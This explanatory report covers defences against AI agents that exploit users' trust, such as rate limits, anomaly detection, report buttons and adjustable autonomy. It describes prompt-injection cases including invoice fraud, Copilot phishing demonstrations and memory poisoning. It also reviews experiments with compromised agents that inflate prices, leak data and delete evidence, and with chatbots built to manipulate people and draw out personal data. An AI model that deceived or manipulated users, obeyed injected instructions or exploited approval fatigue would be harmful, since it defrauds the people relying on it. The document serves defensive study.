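# Defences against AI agents that exploit their users' trust: rate limits, anomaly detection, user reports and adjustable autonomy

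## What is trust exploitation by an AI agent, and which defences are proposed?

An AI agent exploits trust when it uses a person's trust in it to get them to disclose, approve or do something against their own interest. An agent here is an AI system that acts through tools on a user's behalf, such as by sending mail, paying a bill or running commands on a computer. Sometimes an outside attacker has steered the agent, but exploitation can also happen without an attacker, when poor design leads people to trust the agent more than its answers deserve.

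Security specialists commonly propose four defences. A rate limit caps how many requests the agent may put to its user in a given time. Anomaly detection flags behaviour that departs from a rule or from a learned model of normal behaviour, such as a request for a password in the middle of a calendar task. A reporting button lets the user flag a suspicious exchange with one click. An autonomy level sets which actions the agent may take alone, which need the user's approval and which it may never take.

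### How an agent acts and how an attacker steers it

Most agents today run on a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, so it cannot move money by itself. The developer supplies a list of tools, with a description of what each one does and what inputs it needs. The model uses a tool by producing a request, known as a tool call, such as a request to send a certain text to a certain address. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text. The model may then make another tool call, and this repeats until it produces a final answer.

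A confirmation pauses this loop by holding back a tool call until the user approves that specific action. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. Its guide to threats against agents, *Agentic AI* (2025), recommends explicit approval for any tool call that involves financial, medical or administrative functions. Confirmations are attractive because ordinary code can enforce the pause whatever text the model produces. Their weak point is the user, who often has only the agent's own description of the action to go on, and an attacker may have forged that description. Users also become less attentive as confirmations pile up, which is called approval fatigue.

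Attackers usually steer an agent through prompt injection. The model receives the user's requests and the documents it works on as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from other content. The model can therefore follow a sentence in a PDF that reads like an instruction. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, distinguishes direct injection, which overwrites the developer's instructions to the model, from indirect injection, which arrives in material from external sources. Indirect injection matters most for trust exploitation, because in that case the user is the victim and has typed nothing unusual. A compromised agent is one whose behaviour an attacker has steered, through prompt injection or by other means.

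Trust exploitation is a kind of compromise in which the harm happens through something a person says, approves or does. Other compromises don't involve anyone's trust. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents, including a June 2025 demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak data without the user clicking on anything malicious. Nobody asked the user for a secret or an approval, so a limit on such requests would not have prevented the leak.

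### The invoice example

The standard example is OWASP's "AI-Powered Invoice Fraud". An attacker sends a company a document containing an injected instruction to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. Later, an employee asks the company's AI assistant for the supplier's account number. The assistant retrieves the poisoned document along with other matching material, and the model follows the instruction and presents the attacker's account as the supplier's. The employee trusts the reply and makes the wire transfer without the agent handling any money.

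At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, demonstrated several ways of turning Microsoft's Copilot against its users. *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’* (Lazzaro, 2024), published in *Fortune*, describes them. In one, an attacker with no access to anyone's account emails an employee and presents his own bank information as that of a trusted company. When the employee later asks Copilot for that company's details, Copilot can answer with the email's contents. Lazzaro called these attacks proofs of concept, not evidence that hackers were widely using them.

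OWASP's version of the scenario depends on an injected instruction, whereas the email in Lazzaro's version need only contain a false fact. A filter that searches incoming documents for hidden commands might catch the instruction but would not detect the false fact.

Invoice fraud is much older than AI, but an assistant can make it harder to spot. An employee who gets only an account number from the office assistant may not see the sender's address, the date or the clumsy wording in the fraudulent email. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how people perceive agents, offers three reasons why the number then goes unquestioned: people tend to over-trust automated systems and under-check their output (automation bias), they find fluent and confident sources more credible, and a conversational style leads them to apply to software the social rules they apply to people. These established ideas from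 psychology, which the study applies to agents, explain how a person could miss the fraud but not how often this happens.

### Four ways the user comes to harm

An agent can ask the user for a secret, such as a password or card number, or send them somewhere that collects it. In a second scenario from OWASP, a compromised assistant tells the user to click a link, presented as a security update. The link leads to a phishing site, where the attacker takes over the user's account.

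An agent can also obtain approval for a harmful action that it then carries out. In an example from Sotiropoulos, an attacker plants a false entry in an assistant's memory, which influences the assistant's check of a supplier payment. The assistant declares the payment safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and a finance operator approves the fraudulent payment. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of threats to the open-source agent OpenClaw, describes two ways such consent can fail. The agent either performs a sensitive action without asking anyone, or asks so routinely that the user clicks "agree" out of habit.

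In the invoice fraud, the agent gives advice and the user acts on it elsewhere, on a bank's website or by telephone, so this case belongs to neither group.

Finally, a user can be harmed without any attacker, by relying on an agent that is wrong. In *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*, the software developer Velida describes an agent he built to answer questions about his own sleep, weight and exercise data. The agent would report a 23 per cent improvement in his sleep in the same tone whether the figure was right, came from comparing a 30-day month with a 28-day one, or was a plausible number the model made up after a tool call failed.

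How much each defence can do about these harms depends on where it sits in the software. The entries in the table below are inferences from that position, not test results.

| Harm | Rate limit | Anomaly detection | Reporting button | Autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for a secret | Counts the requests; a single one gets through | Can screen the request before it reaches the user | Works at once, if the request strikes the user as odd | Can forbid requests for credentials |
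| The user approves a harmful action | Counts the confirmations; a single well-timed one gets through | Can check the action itself, for example a payee the company has never paid | Works if the user has doubts, often only afterwards | Decides whether the action needs approval or is off limits |
| The user acts on bad advice outside the system | Has nothing to count | Needs a trusted record to compare the advice with | Usually comes after the loss | Has no action to hold back |
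| The user relies on a mistaken agent | Has nothing to count | Can flag an answer with no data behind it | Works if the user checks the answer | Helps only where the agent itself would act on the mistake |

Bad advice is the hardest of these to catch. In the invoice case, the agent's log contains only one question and one answer, which look like hundreds of legitimate ones. There is no sensitive request and no confirmation. Lowering the autonomy level to its minimum, where the agent may only search and answer, would not help, because the answer did the damage. The employee makes the payment in the bank's system under their own login. A bank or an accounts department may well question a new payee, but that is a control on payments and would work the same without an agent.

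SecureFlag's *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM*, a training page for developers, notes that the agent's part can be hard to detect afterwards because the human performs the final audited action. The payment log shows an employee sending money to the wrong account. To find out more, an investigator needs provenance, a record of where data or an instruction came from. A detector could also have used that record to intervene earlier, since the account number came from last week's email and did not match the supplier file. Without such a record, the mistake may go unnoticed until the real supplier asks for its money.

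The public record gives some support to this picture. Kumar and colleagues sorted their 487 records by who took the consequential step. In 36 of them a person acted on an AI system's output, and 31 of those (86 per cent) involved real harm. Where the agent itself acted, the share was 33 per cent. The catalogue collects public disclosures, and its compilers, whose employer sells agent-security products, warn that its counts are not rates, so the difference does not show that advice is more dangerous than action. Researchers publish many technical exploits before anyone suffers from them, whereas bad advice probably comes to light mostly after someone has lost something. That would produce both a high share of harm and a small number of cases.

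Plain mistakes are somewhat easier to detect than bad advice planted by an attacker. Velida points out that an answer full of health figures with no tool call behind it is almost certainly made up, and a log of tool calls makes that visible. His agent also shows that restricting autonomy has limits, because all twelve of its tools can only read data, yet a user could still skip a doctor's appointment because of what it says. A fair share of recorded failures involve no attacker. Kumar and colleagues count 92 of these, 87 with real harm, although in 82 of the 92 (77 of them with real harm) the agent took an action itself rather than only misinforming someone. Security tests can miss failures without an attacker altogether. The same team found that all 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a test set for agents, contained an instruction planted by an attacker.

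### Where the proposals come from

Two OWASP publications are the clearest source for the four defences. *Agentic AI* describes seventeen threats, two of which concern the agent's user. One of these threats, "Human Manipulation", covers invoice fraud and phishing links. OWASP recommends countering it by monitoring whether the agent keeps to its role, giving it fewer tools, limiting its ability to show links, and screening its replies with a filter or another model.

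In "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", an attacker targets the attention of the human in the loop, the person who must review or approve what an automated system does. The attacker floods this reviewer with tasks and adds artificial time pressure and complicated choices to get a rushed approval. OWASP's remedy is to vary human oversight with the risk, so that low-risk decisions go through automatically and people can concentrate on the rest.

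The guide's Playbook 5 lists countermeasures to both threats. It recommends that developers set "frequency thresholds" for notifications, requests and approvals, automate low-risk approvals, put the riskiest items first in the review queue and spread the work among reviewers. It also recommends real-time anomaly detection on the agent's decision-making. One signal it lists is an action that someone first denied and later approved under suspicious conditions. The playbook does not include a report button for users.

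OWASP (2025) released the second publication, its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 9 December 2025. It lists the most critical security risks of agents, and its ninth entry, ASI09 (ASI stands for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative), is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". Sotiropoulos summarises this risk as attackers exploiting users' over-trust through "deception, emotional manipulation, or fake explainability", which leads to unsafe or fraudulent approvals.

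The entry lists nine guidelines for prevention, which Velida quotes one at a time as he checks his own agent against them. One is to provide "a clear option for users to flag suspicious or manipulative agent behavior", and a flag should trigger an automated review or a temporary lockdown of the agent's capabilities. Another is to adjust the agent's autonomy, and the oversight it needs, continuously according to a risk score for the situation. Developers should also require several approval steps before risky actions, monitor the exposure of sensitive data over time, have agents attach provenance to their recommendations, and ensure that previewing an action cannot change anything. They should compare the agent's sequence of actions with an approved pattern and raise an alert at odd detours or skipped checks. The remaining two guidelines cover tamper-proof logs and visual warnings.

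The four defences usually grouped together come from two publications. Anomaly detection and adjustable autonomy appear in both. Rate limits come from Playbook 5 and have no counterpart among the nine guidelines of ASI09, while user reports come from ASI09. In both publications, adjustable autonomy means that the system adjusts the agent's freedom according to risk. Letting users choose the level is a separate idea, and the two can conflict when a user wants to give the agent more freedom than the risk score allows.

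Writers also disagree on what ASI09 covers. Sotiropoulos's summary refers to attackers and approvals, so it fits the fraudulent payment but not the mistaken sleep figure. Kumar and colleagues' catalogue applies the label more broadly, to any case where a human over-relies on deceptive or incorrect output and takes the consequential action. Velida goes further and treats unintentional over-trust as the bigger risk for agents like his. A team that reads the entry as being about attackers will put its effort into catching manipulation, and may miss a wrong number that nobody planted.

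OWASP's advice on explaining an agent's decisions to reviewers seems inconsistent. Playbook 5 recommends AI-assisted summaries of those decisions so that reviewers can work faster, while ASI09 recommends plain-language risk summaries and expressly rules out model-generated rationales. ASI09, the later of the two, seems better founded where an attacker may control the agent, because the explanation then comes from the compromised source. When it announced the Top 10, OWASP (2025) wrote that "confident, polished explanations" had misled human operators into approving harmful actions. It named no case of this, though it cited an attack on Google's Gemini in its line on poisoned memory.

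All of these proposals are expert recommendations, not measured results. OWASP says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to the Top 10, which was also peer reviewed. This is good reason to think the threats deserve attention, but it doesn't show how much any countermeasure reduces them. Playbook 5 proposes frequency thresholds but doesn't suggest a number. Incident reports can't easily supply the missing evidence either. Kumar and colleagues found that, for 390 of the 487 events in their catalogue, the sources contained no information on how any safeguard had performed. They add that successful safeguards rarely appear in public reports.

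## How often do people notice a deceptive agent, and do warnings help?

Reporting buttons and confirmation requests both depend on people noticing that an agent is deceiving them, because the user has to report the agent or refuse the request. The most direct measurement of how often people notice comes from *Are You Sure?*, in which 303 people worked with compromised agents on a test platform built for the study, HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory). People who had seen only a general notice at the start found something odd in 8.6 per cent of cases, compared with 25.0 per cent for those who got an alert that interrupted their work.

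### The HAT-Lab experiment

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Most seemed well placed to spot a fault, since 89 per cent had a university degree, 39 per cent worked in IT or another technical job, and half used language models every day. Each person did three of nine tasks, which took about 40 minutes in all. The instructions described ordinary work, such as choosing the best candidate for a job, and came with realistic material, including CVs, a simulated inbox and a complete code base.

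Every task contained an attack. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the attacks succeeded 98.9 per cent of the time in trial runs.

| Task | What the attack made the agent do |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Spell "University" as "Universität", because of hidden white text in the job advertisement |
| Pick the best job candidate | Overrate one applicant, because of an invisible layer in the CV |
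| Write a medical report | Give a dangerously high depression score to a patient who was not severely depressed |
| Assess a candidate's code | Misjudge its quality, because of a comment in the code |
| Answer a question from the web | Switch off its own search tool and invent citations |
| Suggest a software package | Recommend a malicious package with a deceptively familiar name |
| Book a health appointment and a flight | Copy the user's heart surgery into the flight booking |
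| Answer emails | Send personal data to the attacker, then delete the evidence |
| Compare two ride services | Add $10 to the price of one of them |

In seven of these attacks, as in the invoice fraud, the agent gives the user a tainted answer and the user relies on it. In the booking and email tasks, the agent leaks the data itself, and the user can at most see it happen. None of the attacks makes the agent ask for a password or a payment, so the results are more relevant to bad advice than to sensitive requests.

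Each participant saw one of three warnings. The static notice appeared once, at the start, like a cookie banner. The persistent reminder was a small icon and warning beside every agent reply. The interrupting alert was a dialog box that appeared when the agent produced suspicious output, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing.

The questionnaire asked whether participants had noticed anything "unusual or questionable", and the researchers counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing. By that measure, people noticed something in 8.6 per cent of cases with the static notice, 20.0 per cent with the reminder and 25.0 per cent with the alert. The share who described the attack correctly was lower, at 2.7 per cent with the static notice and 17.2 per cent with the alert. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28 per cent) noticed an attack at some point.

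The researchers attribute the misses mainly to people's absorption in the task. Only 24 per cent of the people who got the static notice noticed it, and one participant missed the risk alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems". Others checked the first few items and trusted the rest. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a similar narrowing of attention in people who supervised web agents on sites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. People and agents together avoided more of the tricks than agents alone, but supervision took mental effort and some of the tricks still worked.

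### Alerts helped most where checking was easy

The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. In the cover-letter task, 6.3 per cent of people noticed something with the static notice and 40 per cent with the alert. In the web-search task, the figures were 9.8 and 50 per cent. The differences were smaller in the ride comparison (7.9 and 15 per cent) and the email task (9.3 and 15 per cent).

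The researchers explain this by the effort that checking takes. Someone who rereads a cover letter can easily see an odd spelling, but to catch the inflated fare, the user would have to find out what the other company charges. The email task was harder still because the agent had deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply, leaving little to find. If this explanation is right, an alert should include the evidence, such as the fare from the rival's own site, and not just tell the user to be careful.

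The explanation is plausible, but it rests on very few people. *Are You Sure?* gives two sets of group sizes. The text describes a balanced random assignment, with 101 people in the static-notice group, 103 in the reminder group and 99 in the alert group, but the tables list 183, 60 and 60. The figure of 25.0 per cent fits the tables better. Sixty people with three tasks each make 180 tasks, and 45 of those are exactly 25.0 per cent. Ninety-nine people make 297 tasks, and no whole number of those rounds to 25.0 per cent.

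Judging by the tables, only about 20 people did each task with an alert, so the 40 per cent in the cover-letter task would be eight people and the 15 per cent in the ride comparison would be three. The overall rise from 8.6 to 25.0 per cent is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between easy and laborious tasks could easily shrink or grow in a larger sample.

The unequal group sizes raise a second doubt. If each participant had been equally likely to get each warning, 183 of the 303 would almost never have ended up in one group. Perhaps the researchers recruited some of the static-notice group separately or at another time, in which case differences between the participants could explain part of the difference between the warnings.

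### What else could explain the numbers

HAT-Lab had no group without a warning and, more importantly, no task without an attack. Some people will answer "Unsure" even about an honest agent, so it is unclear how much of the 8.6 per cent reflects this background doubt. A participant could also answer "Yes" simply because a dialog box about suspicious output is unusual. The share who identified the attack correctly is a safer measure. It rose too, although the wording of an alert may have given some people a hint.

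The alert also works only if something has already flagged the output. The researchers knew where the attacks were because they had planted them, but a real product would need a detector. The detector would miss some attacks and interrupt people over harmless output, and people who have dismissed a dozen false alarms will probably read the next alert less carefully. The attacks were also the same for everyone, whereas a real attacker who knew about the alert could plant text that makes the agent explain the alert away in advance. Both points suggest that 25 per cent is optimistic for an alert of this kind.

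All of these rates are based on what participants reported afterwards, not on whether they picked the manipulated candidate or chose the wrong ride. Someone who felt vaguely uneasy but still went along with the agent therefore counts as having noticed the deception.

One of the study's ten findings, that people know when a task is risky but don't act any more safely, looks doubtful for a different reason. Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3 per cent of the time. In the sample questionnaire, however, the severity question comes with an explanation of the attack, so the rating can't show what participants knew while they were working. The description of the procedure doesn't make clear when they filled in the questionnaire. If they did so between tasks, they began their second and third tasks knowing that such attacks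 happen, which would make the low rates of noticing more striking.

### Do experts notice more?

*Are You Sure?* reports that technical experts noticed problems less often than other participants. With the static notice, experts noticed something in 6.8 per cent of cases and other participants in 9.6 per cent. The figures were 18.4 and 21.5 per cent with the reminder, and 22.2 and 26.5 per cent with the alert. When the agent recommended the malicious software package, none of the experts in the comparison noticed anything, compared with 8.1 per cent of the others. The researchers suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of what the agent produces and assume that the process behind it is sound.

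That may well happen, but the figures are weak evidence for it. The percentages imply that the experts noticed something in 44 of 357 tasks (12.3 per cent) and the others in 84 of 552 (15.2 per cent). If expertise made no difference, a gap of that size would still turn up by chance about one time in five. The two groups also did different tasks, because the researchers steered people with relevant backgrounds towards the medical and programming scenarios. There is stronger statistical evidence that people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something less often than those with less education (4.6 per cent of the time, against 10.7 per cent), but a higher degree is a poor measure of whether someone knows the subject of the task.

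The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) points the other way. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The defects were planted errors rather than attacks. The researchers recorded whether people fixed them, which they did in 28 of 71 tasks. Self-described beginners fixed 16.7 per cent, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures mean little, but the trend is what one would expect. Unlike programming experience, experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

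Expertise probably helps when the product itself is faulty and the expert looks at it closely. It helps less when the product looks fine but the agent relied on a bad source, such as a poisoned developer guide that led it to recommend a package.

In both experiments, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they noticed problems. In HAT-Lab, people who felt very sure of their ability to spot problems noticed about as much as people who did not (8.0 and 8.9 per cent). In the programming study, people who missed a defect rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. A company therefore can't learn much about its exposure by asking employees whether they check the agent's work.

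HAT-Lab's researchers attach more importance to habitual scepticism. Participants who said they relied on their own judgement noticed something odd in 19.6 per cent of cases, against 14.1 per cent for all participants. The rate was 23.2 per cent among those who placed little trust in the agent's output during the task, and 7.0 per cent among the more trusting. This second comparison is hard to interpret, since people who spot something odd will report less trust. Results for trust measured before the experiment conflict. The 85 people who noticed an attack had started with slightly less trust, but another analysis in the same publication finds no difference between people with high and low initial trust.

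### Does a bad experience make people more careful?

Among people given the reminder or the alert, more than 90 per cent of those who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future. The researchers therefore propose a "security flight simulator", in which people learn from staged attacks. But intentions are weak evidence of behaviour, and nobody followed up with these participants to see whether they became more cautious.

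In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, an agent sometimes failed visibly, with a failed check and a comment that explained the problem. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came in the next task, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that people can become less cautious after a single good result.

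Feedback may work better. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 27.8 per cent in the first round to 51.4 per cent in the second. Practice could explain some of that improvement, because there was no control group that went without feedback.

### When a warning makes people trust the agent more

Warnings can also backfire. Among HAT-Lab participants who missed the attack, those who had seen the reminder or the alert often reported a larger increase in trust. One IT professional wrote that the alert had improved "my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warning as evidence that the system was protecting them. Someone who believes that may also assume that all is well when no alert appears, which is dangerous if the detector has missed something.

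The satisfaction ratings show the same pattern. Participants who missed the attack rated the pleasantness of the experience 4.12 out of 5 with the static notice, 4.30 with the reminder and 4.59 with the alert. Those in the alert group who noticed something rated it 3.96. The researchers take the high ratings as evidence that users value a useful interruption. But the highest ratings came from people the alert had failed to protect, so a company that judged its warnings by user satisfaction would draw the wrong conclusion.

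The trust result is limited because the question concerned AI systems in general and participants answered it once, after all three tasks. The study also had no group that saw no warning, so it is unclear how much trust would have grown simply because the agents were useful.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found that warnings lowered trust compared with an unwarned group. In their experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing the person towards risky decisions. The researchers adapted it from one built by Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), who had measured how people's beliefs shifted over 1,035 such conversations in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. About half of the participants saw warnings from the third reply onwards. A label under each manipulative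 reply named the kind of pressure, and a click highlighted the manipulative phrase and explained the hidden motive.

Warnings reduced how far people moved towards the belief the chatbot was promoting by 78 per cent, from 15.3 points to 3.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. People who were warned also had less faith in the chatbot's good intentions (3.5 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale). Their intention to act on its advice was lower too, but warnings reduced it by less than they reduced people's opinion of the chatbot.

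The difference is most likely due to the content of the warnings. HAT-Lab's static notice and reminder told people that agents carry risks in general, whereas a label that points to a particular sentence and names its motive is hard to take as a sign that the system is trustworthy. The experiments also differ in other ways. The chatbot had no tools and gave personal advice, so its users weren't hurrying to finish a task, and the researchers asked about that chatbot rather than AI in general.

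These warnings also had an advantage that no real product would have, because they came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it recorded the tactic it was about to use. When Smith and colleagues had a language model try to recognise the tactics from the conversation alone, its judgements barely agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. The result shows what a specific and accurate warning can do for someone who receives one, but a compromised agent can't be relied on to supply it.

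### People follow advice they doubt

People may suspect an agent and still do as it suggests. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people, none of them security professionals, to set up a work laptop with the help of a security chatbot. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice on the first three tasks. Before the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version they had trained to give harmful advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters, leaving the disk unencrypted or turning off the screen lock.

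Eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. Participants completed 16 of the 30 sabotaged jobs using bad advice. None of them reported suspecting a deception. The researchers nevertheless classed them as distrusting the chatbot in 17 of the 28 sabotaged jobs for which they had a rating. One participant with no experience of firewalls followed the instructions despite having "little confidence in their correctness".

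People were better at spotting bad advice on familiar subjects. Most saw that turning off the screen lock was a bad idea, since it is easy to picture a stranger at an unattended laptop. Fewer objected to running two antivirus programs at once, because a second program sounds like extra protection, although the two can interfere with each other. People also counted accurate directions through the Windows menus in the chatbot's favour, even when the directions led to a harmful setting. An attacker can exploit this by getting all the small, checkable details right.

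This is a small study, and the set-up encouraged obedience. The instructions told participants to act on the chatbot's advice, and participants had no internet access, whereas an employee with doubts could normally search the web or ask a colleague. The study is still better evidence that doubt often fails to change behaviour than HAT-Lab's severity ratings are, because the researchers recorded what people did on the laptop, apart from a few lost logs. The chatbot had no tools, so the result applies most directly to cases where an agent advises and the user acts.

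### Asking for personal information

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a sensitive request. The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve chatbots, each combining one of three language models with one of four sets of instructions. The benign chatbots only conversed, the direct ones kept asking for personal details, and a third type answered the user's question before asking. The fourth type, called reciprocal, also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. Participants could talk about whatever they liked. Afterwards, a program counted the personal details in each conversation, and the participants answered questions about trust and risk.

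More than 90 per cent of those who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed some personal data. For comparison, the researchers gave people a plain form that asked for personal data in return for a more personalised chat, and 24 per cent filled in at least part of it. The direct chatbot and the one that answered first obtained the most details, with no significant difference between them, but they also aroused the most suspicion. Participants found their questions excessive and more often gave them false or incomplete answers. The researchers could confirm false details in 40 cases, 33 of which involved one of these two chatbots.

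The reciprocal chatbot got fewer details than the blunter chatbots but significantly more than the benign one, and people trusted it as much as the benign one. Zhan and colleagues call it the clear winner, which holds if an attacker cares more about truthful answers and an unsuspecting victim than about the number of details. An attacker may not need skilled manipulation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a trial with 233 people in which an agent given only a hidden objective swayed decisions as effectively as one equipped with established psychological tactics.

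Most of what people told the chatbots was fairly harmless, such as their age, hobbies and country. Users might be more guarded about a password or card number. However, nobody in the experiment had given the chatbot access to an inbox or bank account, and an agent that already has such access could offer a more plausible reason for asking. People were uncomfortable with the direct chatbot's questions in a third of its conversations. Hardly anyone objected to the reciprocal chatbot, though it asked for personal data about as often, so a defence that relies on user complaints could miss an agent like it.

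## How does limiting the rate of an agent's requests protect its user?

A rate limit reduces the number of chances an attacker gets to catch the user off guard. It works best against an agent that keeps asking until someone gives in, because it doesn't help the user judge any one request.

### What a limit can count

OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide to attacks on AI systems in use, recommends capping tool calls for each agent and each session, with lower caps for agents that handle untrusted content. Rate limits slow attackers who need many tries to find an input that works. In OWASP's example, an attack that takes 10,000 tries lasts about a week at one try a minute. But a cap on tool calls does little to protect the user's attention. An agent can read fifty files without asking the user anything, and it can ask for a password in a chat reply without calling any tool.

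A cap on how often the agent may make requests of its user, like the frequency thresholds in OWASP's Playbook 5, directly protects the user's attention. A limit on repeats also protects it by barring the agent from making a refused request again, either for some time or permanently.

Developers can also cap the total value or number of irreversible actions, such as payments or deletions. This cap protects the user's money or files rather than their attention, and it still applies after the user has approved something they shouldn't have.

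As with confirmations, ordinary code has to enforce all these limits, not the model.

### The token bucket

The token bucket is a common way to enforce a rate limit. It allows short bursts of requests but limits the average rate over a longer time. The "bucket" is a counter that starts full, with *b* tokens, and gains *r* tokens per hour, but never holds more than *b*. When the agent wants to ask the user something, the software checks the counter. If there is at least one token, the software removes one and shows the request. Otherwise, it holds the request back.

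At most *b* + *rt* requests can reach the user in any period of length *t*, because each request uses one token, the bucket holds at most *b* tokens at the start, and at most *rt* more arrive before the period ends. With *b* = 3 and *r* = 1 per hour, the agent can ask three questions in quick succession and then one an hour, for a total of 3 + 8 = 11 in eight hours. A simple counter that allows 11 requests per eight-hour shift would have the same total, but the agent could ask all 11 within a minute.

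The developer must also decide what happens to a request when the bucket is empty. The software can reject it, queue it or combine it with others in a summary. Queuing delays requests but doesn't reduce their number. Whichever option the developer chooses, the action that needs approval has to wait. If the software let it go ahead because the agent had reached its request limit, an attacker could bypass confirmation by having the agent ask a few trivial questions first.

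### Cool-downs, lockouts and spending caps

A token bucket limits requests regardless of the user's answers, whereas a cool-down starts when the user refuses one. The agent might have to wait an hour before asking again after the first refusal and a day after the second. A third could trigger a lockout, which blocks that kind of request until the user allows it again in the settings. The software should identify repeat requests by the action, such as a payment to the same account, because a language model can easily reword the question.

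A spending cap usually needs two limits, one on each payment and one on the total. With a total limit of $200 a day, an attacker who fools the user gets at most $200 that day, however many payments the user approves. If the cap covered only single payments, an attacker could easily evade it by splitting a large sum into small ones. OWASP also recommends cumulative limits across a chain of tool calls. The cap is safest with the bank or card issuer, where the agent can't raise it. It offers little protection when a single action may do all the harm, such as leaking a password or deleting a database.

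### How much a limit reduces the risk

Suppose a user carelessly approves each harmful request with probability *p*, independently of the others. The user refuses all *n* requests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 per cent, 60 requests give the attacker about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The bucket described above allows only 11 of those requests in eight hours, which lowers the chance to about 43 per cent, but any single request the user sees still has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding.

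| Harmful requests that reach the user | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, with no limit | 45% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 11, with the bucket over eight hours | 10% | 43% | over 99.9% |
| 3, with a lockout after three refusals | 3% | 14% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 83% |

The outer columns use measured values. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that about 1 per cent of users accept a simple login request on the first try. The 83 per cent comes from an experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), with Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user to approve commands. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. Early in a session, about 17 per cent refused,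 so about 83 per cent approved.

A cap helps a lot when careless approvals are rare, but it hardly matters when people approve almost everything, because the first request usually succeeds. The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. Even so, a real user would have to be far more careful than the testers for the 5 per cent column to apply.

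The assumption that requests succeed independently is doubtful too, partly because people differ. If one user in twenty approves everything and the other nineteen approve nothing, a single request has a 5 per cent chance of success, and sending the same user 60 requests doesn't raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Data on browser prompts suggest a similar pattern. In *Default to "Never Allow" for notification permission prompt denials*, Mozilla developer johannh cites an analysis of websites that asked to send notifications. Users accepted 52 per cent of first prompts, 14 per cent after one refused or ignored prompt, and under 1 per cent after ten or more. Most people who wanted notifications had accepted them at once, so the later prompts mainly reached people who didn't want them.

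However, repeated prompts may tire users and make them less careful. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of testers who refused the dangerous command fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful to begin with. If fatigue does explain most of the drop, sparing users the harmless prompts would help them catch the harmful one, but about five in six would still miss it.

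The same figures suggest that lockouts would protect few people, because they only work for users who refuse dangerous commands. If each tester had faced three such commands and had a 13.6 per cent chance of refusing each, only about one in 400 would have refused all three and triggered a lockout.

### What browsers learned from limiting prompts

Browser makers have tested limits on prompts with millions of people. These prompts ask whether a website may send notifications, which are usually more of a nuisance than a danger, so the results apply only partly to agents.

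Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, counted 1.45 billion of these prompts in one month, and users accepted about one in sixty. Firefox had allowed sites to ask again each time someone visited in a new tab, in case people needed several visits to decide. But in about 85 per cent of acceptances, the user had never clicked "Not Now" before. Mozilla therefore replaced "Not Now" with "Never" in Firefox 70, which stops the site from asking again. Even if the remaining acceptances were all genuine changes of mind, the new rule could prevent only about 15 per cent of acceptances, and users can still revisit their decision.

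Starting with Firefox 72, a site also had to wait for the user to click, tap or press a key before it could ask. In Mozilla's study, users accepted only about 1 per cent of prompts overall, but when the first prompt followed such an action, existing users accepted 24 per cent and new users 56 per cent. Timing may not explain all of that gap, because sites that wait for a click may also be more likely to offer something useful.

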